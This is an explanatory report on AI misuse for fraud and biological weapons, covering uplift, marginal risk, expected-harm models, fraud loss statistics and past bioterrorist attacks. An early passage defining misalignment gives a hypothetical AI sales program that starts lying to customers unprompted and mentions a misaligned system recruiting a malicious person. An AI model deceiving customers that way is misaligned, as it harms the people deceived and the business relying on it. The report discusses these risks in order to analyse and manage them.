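# AI misuse for fraud and for biological weapons: the evidence and how each risk is managed

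## What AI misuse is and why fraud and biological weapons are compared

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. The systems are mostly general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very large amounts of text and other data, which enables them to write, translate, program and answer technical questions on almost any subject. Criminals can use the same abilities that help nurses and accountants. Fraud and biological weapons are two of the harmful uses that most worry governments and AI companies, but they are very different. Fraud happens every day, and a single case usually hurts one person or firm. Biological attacks are very rare, but a successful one could kill a great many people.

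### Misuse, accidents and AI acting on its own

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), separates AI misuse from malfunctions and systemic risks. In one malfunction it describes, an AI system told bereaved passengers about a reduced fare that did not exist. A passenger who believes this loses money, much as a fraud victim does, but nobody intended the loss. Systemic risks, such as the loss of jobs, arise when whole societies adopt AI.

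In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish misuse, misalignment and mistakes by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake, it causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, it is misuse if a business owner tells an AI sales program to collect money for a charity that does not exist. It is misalignment if the owner asks only for higher sales and the program starts lying to customers on its own, and a mistake if the program misreads a price list. Shah and colleagues accept that real cases can mix these categories, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it.

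Their definition depends on the developer's wishes, so it leaves out some harmful uses. If criminals build a chatbot for writing scam messages and sell it to other criminals, the harm is what the developer wanted and does not count as misuse. For the study of fraud, it makes more sense to count any deliberate harmful use, whoever built the tool.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that in misuse, the system may function exactly as its designers intended. Better accuracy would have spared the bereaved passengers, but it would not stop a swindler and might even help one. Defences against misuse have to limit who can use the model and what an attacker can get from it, and help everyone else resist what the attacker does next. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which gives draft guidelines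 for developers, treats the model as only one element of the risk, alongside the attacker's motives and resources and society's defences.

### How a model could lower a barrier

Many people who might do serious harm never do, because they lack something they would need. A general model could supply some of it.

An AI model can supply knowledge by gathering facts scattered across books and websites and explaining them at the reader's level. Bengio and colleagues conclude that novices can find and understand relevant information faster this way than by searching the internet alone. A model can also supply some skill. If it accepts pictures, sound and video, it can do a little of what an experienced person does when they watch a beginner work and see why something has gone wrong. It can supply labour too, by keeping up thousands of conversations in a day, far more than one person could. It also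 writes fluently in languages its user does not speak, and it does all of this quickly.

AI probably helps fraudsters most with labour, language and speed, since lying for money takes little specialist knowledge. With biological weapons, the main worry is that AI could supply knowledge and skill. A 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, listed "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological weapons among the dangers of powerful models. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw help for less-skilled people and states as the chief threat from AI in this field. The survey collected informed opinions and did not measure the risk directly.

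Help of this kind matters only if it reaches the step that was holding the person back. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Others need physical equipment or work in the physical world. On biological weapons, some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices. It is also disputed whether a model would mainly turn novices into capable attackers or mainly save time for people who already have the training. The second would add far fewer new attackers, but the people it helped would be the most likely to succeed.

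### Uplift and marginal risk

The help a model gives is usually called uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with AI than with the other tools they would have had, such as web search. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a harmless example. The company, which makes Claude, randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. One team had Claude. The other had only the internet and its own ingenuity, according to a follow-up with the same title (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026). The team with Claude completed more tasks and needed about half the time. Only that team made real progress towards a robot that could find and bring back a ball unaided.

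The second team's internet connection matters because hardly anyone works with no tools at all. Without it, the gap between the teams would have looked bigger but meant less. The trial was also very small, with eight people in two teams. One gifted programmer on either side could have shifted the result, so the trial is more useful as an example of uplift than as a measurement of it.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already make possible. If another company now released a model as good with robot dogs as Claude was, a team using it would again finish in half the time, so its uplift over web search would be large. But the release would change almost nothing, because anyone who wanted that help could already get it from Claude. Likewise, a model can give a great deal of uplift on a dangerous task and pose little marginal risk if the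 same people can already use an equally helpful model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and describes how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist. The analyst then gives evidence that the model adds to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Some had shown that a model could produce worrying material without establishing whether a web search would find the same material. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that the danger has grown.

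This approach can miss a gradual rise in risk because it compares each new model with the models already available, which keep improving. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by five percent, the total rise is about 63 percent, even though no single release looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of build-up. An analyst can guard against it by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

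### Two very different crimes

Fraud is deception for gain. A biological weapon is a germ, or a poison of the kind living things produce, that someone releases deliberately to cause disease or death. The table summarizes what is typical of each.

| | Fraud | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who attempts it | Very many people, from lone swindlers to organised gangs | Very few states, groups or individuals |
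| How often | Constantly, in every country | Rarely; years can pass between known attempts |
| Harm from one success | Usually money, from small sums to millions | Anything from no casualties to a pandemic |
| How soon people notice | Often within days or weeks, though some victims never report it | Perhaps only once people fall ill, by which time an infection may have spread |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Sometimes, if a bank stops or refunds the payment | Treatment and quarantine can limit an outbreak, but nothing reverses the deaths |

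The harm from a single case varies widely for both crimes. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors, as well as ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative, though a smaller sum may be all a pensioner has. Among biological weapons, only contagious germs could cause a pandemic, because poisons do not pass from person to person. Expected harm is the number of attempts per year times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the harm of a success. It can be high for fraud because there are so many attempts, and for biological weapons because the worst success would be so bad.

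The contrast also affects how much can be known about each risk. Fraud leaves victims, bank records and police reports, so defenders can see new methods appear and respond to them. But Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or costly AI-enabled fraud is, partly because people and institutions are embarrassed to report it. Many victims also could not say whether AI was involved.

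Precautions against biological weapons cannot responsibly wait for actual cases. Shah and colleagues argue that this is true of severe harms in general. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical, and Bengio and colleagues note that a study could breach national security law or the treaty banning biological weapons. Researchers therefore tend to measure how much a model helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and it is unclear how far the results apply to the dangerous tasks. The same models raise the same question in both fields, but the evidence on fraud consists largely of real incidents that nobody has counted well, while the evidence on biology consists largely of careful measurements on these harmless tasks.

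### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Most of what a general AI model can do is dual-use. A persuasive letter may raise money for a real hospital or a fictitious one. Software that copies voices can give a patient who can no longer speak something close to their own voice, but it can also be used to deceive a grandmother. In biology, a question about how a virus behaves may come from someone designing a vaccine or someone designing a weapon.

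Legitimate and harmful requests often look the same because the model cannot see the user's intention. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five possible cases of biological misuse. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company found intent hard to determine in these cases, especially when sophisticated users hid their motives.

Any restriction therefore hinders honest users too, but to a different degree in each field. A model that refused to write persuasive messages would be much less useful to shops and charities. Far fewer people need the most sensitive details of pathogen research, and many of them work in institutions that can vouch for them. A developer can more easily refuse such requests from the general public, although refusing too much still slows medicine.

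### Models behind a service and models anyone can download

A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend heavily on how people reach the model. Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT sends requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can keep records, block a request, close an account or add a new safeguard for everyone overnight.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside its developer's control. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's answers. Releasing them does not make a model fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a developer can take down the original download but cannot recall copies or, by default, see how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

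Open release lets a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. It also lets researchers inspect the model and groups with little money adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Whether these benefits outweigh the added danger depends on what the model can do and what is already available.

Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, safeguards on a company's service delay uncontrolled access to a capability more than they prevent it. The delay may already be over for fraud, because fluent, convincing writing does not require the newest model. It could still be valuable for biological weapons if society uses the time to strengthen its other defences.

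### Why the date of a study matters

Models at the end of 2026 are much stronger than those in most published studies, and the robot dog result was outdated within a year. Less than a year after the first experiment, Ilie and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, operate the same kind of robot by itself. AI Beat (2026) reported that it took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the four tasks that all the teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the people with the older Claude and 361 for those without it. The first experiment had found that a model from August 2025 roughly halved the time people needed, but by June 2026 those tasks no longer required a human team.

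Bengio and colleagues judge that early biology studies finding little or no uplift also went out of date quickly. A study that found no help from a 2023 model is weak evidence about a 2026 model, but one that found substantial help probably still gives a lower limit on what newer models could do without safeguards, since models seldom lose abilities from one generation to the next. Members of the public may get less help than that from newer models if developers have since tightened the safeguards.

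## How lower barriers change the expected harm

AI can add to the harm from a crime by raising any of the three factors that make up expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

To find how much harm AI adds, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this product with and without AI for each type of attack, then adds up the differences. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the expected harm, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. In this calculation, the same model adds less harm if its developer offers it only to vetted users, and it can add more if it is open-weight.

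### Which factor AI changes

In fraud, AI most plausibly increases the number of attempts, because it saves labour. It may also make the lies more convincing, which would raise the chance of success. The harm from each successful fraud probably changes least, since victims can lose only what they have or can borrow.

In biology, the main worry is that AI could help with knowledge and skill, so it would most plausibly raise the chance that an attack succeeds. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), the most common explanation for why terrorists have never caused an epidemic is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. If that is right, a model that made success more likely could also increase the number of attempts by drawing in people who would otherwise not have tried. If the real reason is that hardly anyone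 wants to cause an epidemic, lower barriers matter much less.

Research on cyberattacks also suggests that no single factor explains the change in expected harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the added harm, in proportions that varied by attack.

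### When a fraud attempt pays

For a fraudster who only wants money, an attempt is worth making when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam works on 1 person in 10,000 and brings in $5,000 when it does, so an attempt earns 50 cents on average. If each attempt costs $1 in time and other expenses, the fraudster loses an average of 50 cents per attempt and will soon give up. If AI cuts the cost to five cents, the fraudster makes an average profit of 45 cents per attempt.

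The scam in this example is no more convincing than before, and each victim loses the same amount. But nobody would run it for long at $1 a try, while at five cents someone could profitably try it on a million people, about 100 of whom would lose a total of $500,000. A modest fall in cost can therefore cause a sudden jump in harm if it makes an unprofitable scam profitable.

Cheaper attempts also make more people worth approaching. A fraudster who spends $1 per attempt needs at least one victim in every 5,000 people to break even, but at five cents per attempt, one in 100,000 is enough.

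### Why replies were the costly part

Long before chatbots, email made it almost free to contact one more stranger. Herley (2012) pointed out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that the laborious part came afterwards. The fraudster had to carry on a long personal correspondence with everyone who answered the first message, and that work was wasted on the many who saw through the story or lost their nerve before sending any money.

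Herley used this to explain why so many scam emails told a notorious and absurd story about a fortune in West Africa. A more believable story would have attracted more people who would eventually pay, but it would also have attracted many more who would reply but never pay, and the profit would have been lower. Sceptical people ignored the absurd story, so the sender spent no effort on them.

In one worked example from Herley's model, a successful attack earns a fraudster nine times what a failed one costs. Shown one person who would pay and one who would not, the fraudster picks the right one 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable plan is to pursue 82 percent of those who would pay and 18 percent of everyone else. If only one person in 100 would pay, the most profitable plan is to pursue 34 percent of those who would pay and 1.3 percent of everyone else.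 A tenfold drop in the share of people who would pay therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of about 24.

Suppose good prospects remain one in 100 and AI cuts the cost of each correspondence to a tenth. Under the same equations, the fraudster's best plan is again to pursue 82 percent of the good prospects and 18 percent of the others. The number of victims rises by a factor of about 2.4, while the number of people the fraudster engages rises more than elevenfold. The success rate falls from 21 percent to about 4 percent, so an analyst who looked only at that rate might miss the increase in victims.

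Lower costs also help fraudsters who start with little money. Herley considers attempts that cost $20 each and succeed one time in 1,000. Even if such a scam is profitable on average, the fraudster has a 37 percent chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attempts and losing $20,000. At $1 an attempt, the same 1,000 failures would cost $1,000, which many more people could afford to lose.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails actually succeed. Newcomers may copy a familiar story because doing so takes little effort. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for the wording, but the point about labour does not depend on that explanation, because somebody had to answer the replies whatever the first email said.

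AI does not remove every obstacle to fraud. Herley notes that turning stolen account details into cash also takes work, including recruiting people to move the money, and a fluent chatbot does little to help if a bank blocks the transfer. But the basic formula leaves out some of the harm because it counts only successful attempts. When scammers contact everybody, people who never pay still lose time and become warier of honest messages. Herley thinks that for mass attacks such as spam, this wider harm may be many times what attackers take.

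### Success as a chain of stages

A biological attack has many stages, and an attacker who fails at any one of them fails altogether. It is therefore more useful to model the chance of success stage by stage. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks by multiplying the chances of passing each stage.

Small improvements at every stage of an attack can raise the chance of success more than a large improvement at one stage. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. Both numbers are invented, and the stages do not stand for real steps. The chance of passing all five is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 50 percent, the overall chance becomes five times as large, or 1 in 20,000. If AI instead doubles the chance at every stage to 20 percent, the overall chance becomes 32 times as large,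 or about 1 in 3,100.

However, the overall chance of success can never be higher than the chance at the hardest stage. If four stages each have a 50 percent chance of success and the fifth has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the attacker succeeds once in 160,000 attempts on average. Perfect help with the four easier stages would raise this only to 1 in 10,000, a sixteenfold gain. A test that finds a large improvement at one stage therefore does not by itself show how much the overall risk has changed.

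Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that real biological threats have one stage at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, and that AI can't help much with it because someone would have to collect the missing information in the real world. In Montague's view, only an attacker with large resources could get past this stage. If this is correct, help for novices poses little risk of the very worst outcomes. But Montague reasons from general principles, without measurements of how hard each stage is. The argument also covers only new agents capable of a global catastrophe, and a smaller attack could still kill many people.

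AI can also change which stage of an attack is hardest, so a stage that limits the risk from today's AI models may not limit the risk from later ones. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post from the research group SaferAI, describes a model of a cyberattack in which one stage was the bigger obstacle for attackers without AI, but a different stage was the bigger obstacle for attackers with the best AI of late 2025.

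### When the stages are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage gives the overall chance of success only if each probability is for attackers who have passed all the earlier stages. Using the average for all attackers instead can give a badly wrong answer, because people who pass the first stage are often more skilled than the rest and so more likely to pass the second.

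Suppose that one attacker in ten is an expert who passes each of five stages 90 percent of the time, while the other nine pass each stage only about 1 percent of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is about 10 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. But the experts succeed 59 percent of the time, so about 6 percent of all attempts succeed, which is nearly 6,000 times the rate found by multiplying the averages.

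AI could link the stages in other ways. A model that is good at one kind of technical advice is probably good at related kinds, so a new release may help with several stages at once. The model's mistakes may also affect several stages, because a user who cannot recognise bad advice at one stage is unlikely to recognise it at the next.

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*, 2020) models these differences between attackers. It assumes very many weak actors and very few powerful ones. An actor's chance of passing a stage starts near zero, climbs steeply as the actor's power increases, and levels off near certainty. They found that a biological attack, if one occurred, would probably come from a powerful actor. But as the number of stages falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

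The table illustrates why with invented numbers. One strong group has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each stage, and 10,000 weak individuals each have a 10 percent chance. The group and each individual make one attempt.

| Stages to pass | Expected successes, strong group | Expected successes, all weak individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 10 |

Removing stages barely helps the strong group, which would probably have passed them anyway. Each stage removed makes the weak individuals ten times as likely to succeed. If AI made two stages trivial, most of the risk would come from people who had previously posed very little. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines the chance of success, so AI that removed only easy stages would not shift the risk in this way.

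### From a test result to a yearly risk

A paper by Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, connects tests of AI models with the risk of bioterrorism by multiplying six factors, from the number of people with the necessary means to the number of deaths. It considers only epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Most test results inform only one or two of the factors. Estimates of the others have to come from case studies, comparisons with similar events and expert judgement.

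Righetti then supposes that a future model reaches two specified levels of ability and that nobody adds new safeguards. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rises roughly sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent a year. The ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the model and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. States and larger groups would need a separate analysis.

### Heavy tails and quiet years

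Even with a 1 percent chance of an attack each year, most years pass without one. This makes the risk hard to judge from experience, especially when harm has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Most disease outbreaks, for example, kill few people, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and that the 1918 influenza killed 2 percent of the world's population.

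A hypothetical attack that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people causes an average of 5,000 deaths a year, although the toll in any actual year would be either zero or a million. There is a 78 percent chance that 50 years will pass without an attack, in which case the average over those years would be zero. If one attack did occur in that time, the average would be 20,000 deaths a year, four times too high.

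After 50 years without an attack, the yearly chance is unlikely to have been above about 6 percent, because an attack would probably have happened by then. But 50 years is too short to show whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000, a difference that changes the expected deaths tenfold.

An increase in the risk would be just as hard to notice. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack in this example from 0.5 to 1 percent. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 95 to 90 percent. A decade without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that AI had not raised the risk.

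Past years may also be a poor guide because the barriers were higher then. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity and small scale of past bioterrorism mostly to technical limits. If that opinion is right, the record of past attacks can't be used to predict what would happen without those limits.

Fraud is much easier to learn about from experience. In the earlier example, a million attempts would produce about 100 victims, usually between 80 and 120, so a rise to 200 would be obvious. A few very large thefts can distort the total money lost in a year, but no single scam outweighs all the others the way one pandemic could outweigh every earlier biological attack.

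### The objection that the probabilities are invented

If there are too few past cases to measure the probabilities for biological weapons, someone has to estimate them, and multiplying six guesses may only make them look scientific. The US National Academies raised a similar concern about the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, noting that its numbers and its ranking of threats depended on assumptions at each of the model's many steps. Righetti acknowledges that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models, and that forecasters of rare events learn little from checking their predictions against the past.

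The evidence is especially weak in biology. Anterola and colleagues offered illustrative numbers for cyberattacks but decided they could not defend a numerical threshold for biological risk. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said uncertain data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to measure how much AI helps. Many still thought that meaningful reductions in risk were already possible.

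SaferAI answers this objection with an example from nuclear power. When American regulators began the first systematic estimate of the chance of a reactor accident, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study drew intense criticism when it came out in 1975, and the regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. But it had identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from faults of that kind. Because the study set out its assumptions, critics could find the ones they disagreed with and improve them.

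The comparison is imperfect because nobody can run repeated trials of a terrorist's intentions, as engineers can with valves and pumps. One reader of the SaferAI post argued that asking experts directly for the total damage would be more accurate than multiplying many small estimates, but still wanted the experts to explain their reasoning so that their forecasts would be easier to check. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They hope that explicit numbers will help experts see where they disagree.

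Comparisons are often more reliable than the totals behind them. Suppose Righetti overestimated the deaths from an epidemic tenfold. The expected deaths would be ten times too high both with and without the new model, so the ratio between them would not change. The ratio still depends on how much AI helps and whether that help leads more people to try, so those are the most valuable things to study.

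A range of estimates can also be enough to settle a decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard costs $100 million a year. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 0.01 percentage points. Righetti's central estimates imply that the hypothetical model adds 0.85 points. Even if the true figure were only a tenth of that, the safeguard would pay for itself by preventing an eighth of the added risk. A safeguard costing $5 billion a year would have to lower the chance by 0.5 points. It might be worth buying on the central estimate, but not if the true figure were a tenth as large. More precise arithmetic could not settle that decision without better evidence.

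## Records of past harm and expert forecasts

Several organisations have estimated the losses from fraud and agree that the total is very large. They can say much less about how much of the money AI helped to steal, partly because nobody can observe what the same criminals would have stolen without it. Investigators have studied the known biological attacks closely, but there have been so few that estimates of future risk depend heavily on forecasts.

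### What victims told the FBI

People in the United States who lose money online can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2 percent) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent of the total). Investment scams, in which criminals often show victims fake profits to draw in more of their savings, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million.

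The FBI applies the AI label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Whether it does depends largely on what the victim noticed and wrote down, so the label can miss cases. Someone who spent three months messaging a chatbot they believed was a new friend has no reason to mention AI. The label can also include cases where the criminals used no AI. A victim who put money into a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software would probably mention AI, even if a person wrote every message. The published figures do not show how common either error is.

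The report notes that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion and treats the gap between this and the $632 million as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the gap does not show this, because it would also exist if most investment scams still relied on people. The FBI itself describes large operations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers to run these scams.

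The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,699 in all complaints, but this does not show that AI makes each fraud more damaging. Much of the difference arises because investment scams, which cause unusually large losses, make up a larger share of the AI complaints. Averages for individual crimes, calculated from the FBI's totals, are higher in the AI complaints for some crimes but not for others.

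| Type of fraud | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech or customer support | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and false friendship | $40,100 | $30,400 |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send a payment. Only 135 complaints about this crime mentioned AI, so a few large thefts could explain the high average. The figures by type of crime are also incomplete, adding up to about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints. The figures for all complaints fall short of their total too.

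The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so the complaints can't yet show a trend. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused all the losses in the AI-labeled complaints, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise. AI's real contribution could be larger if victims failed to notice its use, or smaller if some of the thefts would have happened without it.

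### Why estimates of the total differ

Complaint records omit victims who never report their losses. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026 and asked whether a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household into losing money during 2025. About 6 percent said it had happened to them personally, which implies about 15 million victims nationwide. Multiplying the number of victims by their average loss of $4,371 gives about $68 billion.

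Victims reported only 13 percent of the scams in the survey to the Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumer complaints, or to federal law enforcement. They reported 20 percent of scams costing $2,000 or more to these agencies, compared with 3 percent of those costing less than $125. This tendency to report larger losses helps explain why Gallup's count of victims was about 33 times the FBI's count of online fraud complaints, while its figure for money lost was only about four times the FBI's.

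The survey total is very uncertain, and Gallup gives a 95 percent confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The median loss in the scams people described was $500, but the average was more than ten times that because a few people lost tens of thousands. Going by the percentages, only about 300 respondents were victims themselves. One more victim with a loss of $500,000 would have raised the national estimate by about $26 billion.

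Gallup also left out some losses, because it asked only about the most costly scam in each household and excluded card fraud and identity theft unless someone had personally deceived the victim. The survey's funders were banks, telephone and technology companies, and industry groups, including JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta. Some of these companies have an interest in how the public understands scams, but Gallup published its questions and its calculation, so others can check them.

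About 12 percent of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake (a fake but realistic image, video or voice), in the judgement of the people who described them. This is several times the share in the FBI complaints, probably in part because Gallup asked about AI directly. With 472 affected households in the sample, the true share of such answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 17 percent. If scams with AI cost the same on average as the others, they would account for about $8 billion of the $68 billion, but the survey does not show whether their average cost is the same.

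The Consumer Federation of America, a nonprofit, has published higher totals. Newser's *Americans May Be Losing $119B a Year to Scams* (2026) reported the group's estimate of at least $119 billion a year, compared with $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024. The group's later estimate is $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion in AI-enabled fraud.

Both of the later figures are about seven times the FBI's figures for 2025, as they would be if the Federation had assumed that victims report about one dollar in seven. If it did scale up the complaints this way, its AI figure has the same weaknesses as the FBI's label and does not independently confirm it. The multiplier may also be too high, because Gallup's results suggest that victims who report a scam have usually lost more than those who don't. Even if only one victim in seven reports, the complaints would then cover more than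 a seventh of the money.

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Total losses | AI-related part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI | Complaints from people and businesses | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion, if the complaint mentions AI |
| Gallup | Survey of adults about their own losses | $68 billion | 12 percent of scams, in the respondents' judgement |
| Consumer Federation of America | Estimate that includes unreported losses | $148.2 billion | $6.3 billion |

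Small changes in survey wording also have large effects on the reported number of victims. Gallup's 6 percent refers to people who lost money to a deception in one year, and 24 percent said this had happened at some point in their adult lives. A poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC also counted people who had lost personal information, and its result was about three in ten, according to Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). A survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, included people whose sensitive information someone had obtained and used fraudulently, and its figure was 38 percent. Anyone comparing such surveys from different years could mistake a change of definition for a rise in fraud.

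Official figures from Europe leave the same question open. The Office for National Statistics, which interviews a large sample of residents for its Crime Survey for England and Wales, estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31 percent more than a year earlier. The estimate includes frauds that victims never reported, so it is a better guide to the trend than complaints. But the headline figures do not separate out frauds that involved AI, so they can't show how much of the rise AI caused. Europol, the European Union's police agency, predicted in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that online fraud would outpace other serious crime, partly because of AI. It based that forecast largely on police intelligence and had no count of AI cases to support it.

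### The short record of biological attacks

Righetti cites a study by Tin and colleagues (2022) as evidence that bioterrorism is rare. They searched a database of terrorist attacks worldwide and found 33 that involved biological agents between 1970 and 2019. These attacks caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries, and most of the injuries came from one incident.

In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, with a bacterium that causes food poisoning. At least 751 people fell ill, and nobody died. The group's aim was to keep voters at home during a county election, which limited the harm. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The cause emerged about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused former associates of crimes. Without those accusations, the largest bioterrorist attack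 in American history might have been recorded as an accident, and other small attacks may have been.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill large numbers of people, and it had plenty of money and some members with scientific training. It spent years in the early 1990s trying to make and use biological weapons, but these attempts caused no known deaths. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), who interviewed former members in prison, attributed the biological failures partly to a lack of practical skill and partly to the sect's rigid hierarchy, which made it harder for members to develop the work and judge its progress honestly.

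In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that an experienced scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, acting alone, had sent them. The suspect died before any trial, and the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The letters told recipients what they contained, and health authorities advised about 10,000 people to take preventive antibiotics. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had more expertise than a novice could get from a chatbot.

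These cases, mainly Aum Shinrikyo, give some support to the view that a lack of skill has held attackers back. They also suggest other limits, such as the attackers' aims, their organisation and the speed of the medical response. AI advice might have helped the sect with technical mistakes. It is less clear that it would have helped with leaders who did not want to hear bad news, although a model that let one person do a team's work could make organisation matter less.

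### What years without a catastrophe can show

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has caused an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. A statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three implies that if an event has not happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is probably no higher than about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the chance of *n* years passing without an event, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the event has a chance *p* of happening each year. The highest value of *p* still reasonably compatible with such a record makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a value of *p* very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

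For the 80 years from 1945 to 2025, the upper limit is 3/80, or about 3.8 percent a year. Counting only the 50 years since modern genetic engineering began raises it to 6 percent, as in the earlier example of quiet years. The record is also compatible with a much lower risk, such as one in a million.

It would take 200 years without such an epidemic to bring the limit down to 1.5 percent a year, and 1,000 years to bring it down to 0.3 percent. Those are the two main figures in the best-known expert forecast, so the historical record can't show which is closer to the truth. The rule also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but AI could change that chance.

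Including accidents changes the answer. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. One common estimate of its death toll is 700,000. With one such event in 80 years, the simplest estimate of the rate is 1.25 percent a year, and the upper limit rises to about 6 percent. The origin of Covid-19 is also still disputed.

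### Covid-19 as a yardstick

Whatever its origin, Covid-19 gives an idea of what a severe pandemic costs. In October 2020, the economists Cutler and Summers estimated that it would cost the United States about $16 trillion, assuming it was largely under control by the autumn of 2021. Of this, $7.6 trillion was lost economic output, and the rest was a monetary value for early deaths, lasting illness and damage to mental health. The International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that global lost output would reach $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024.

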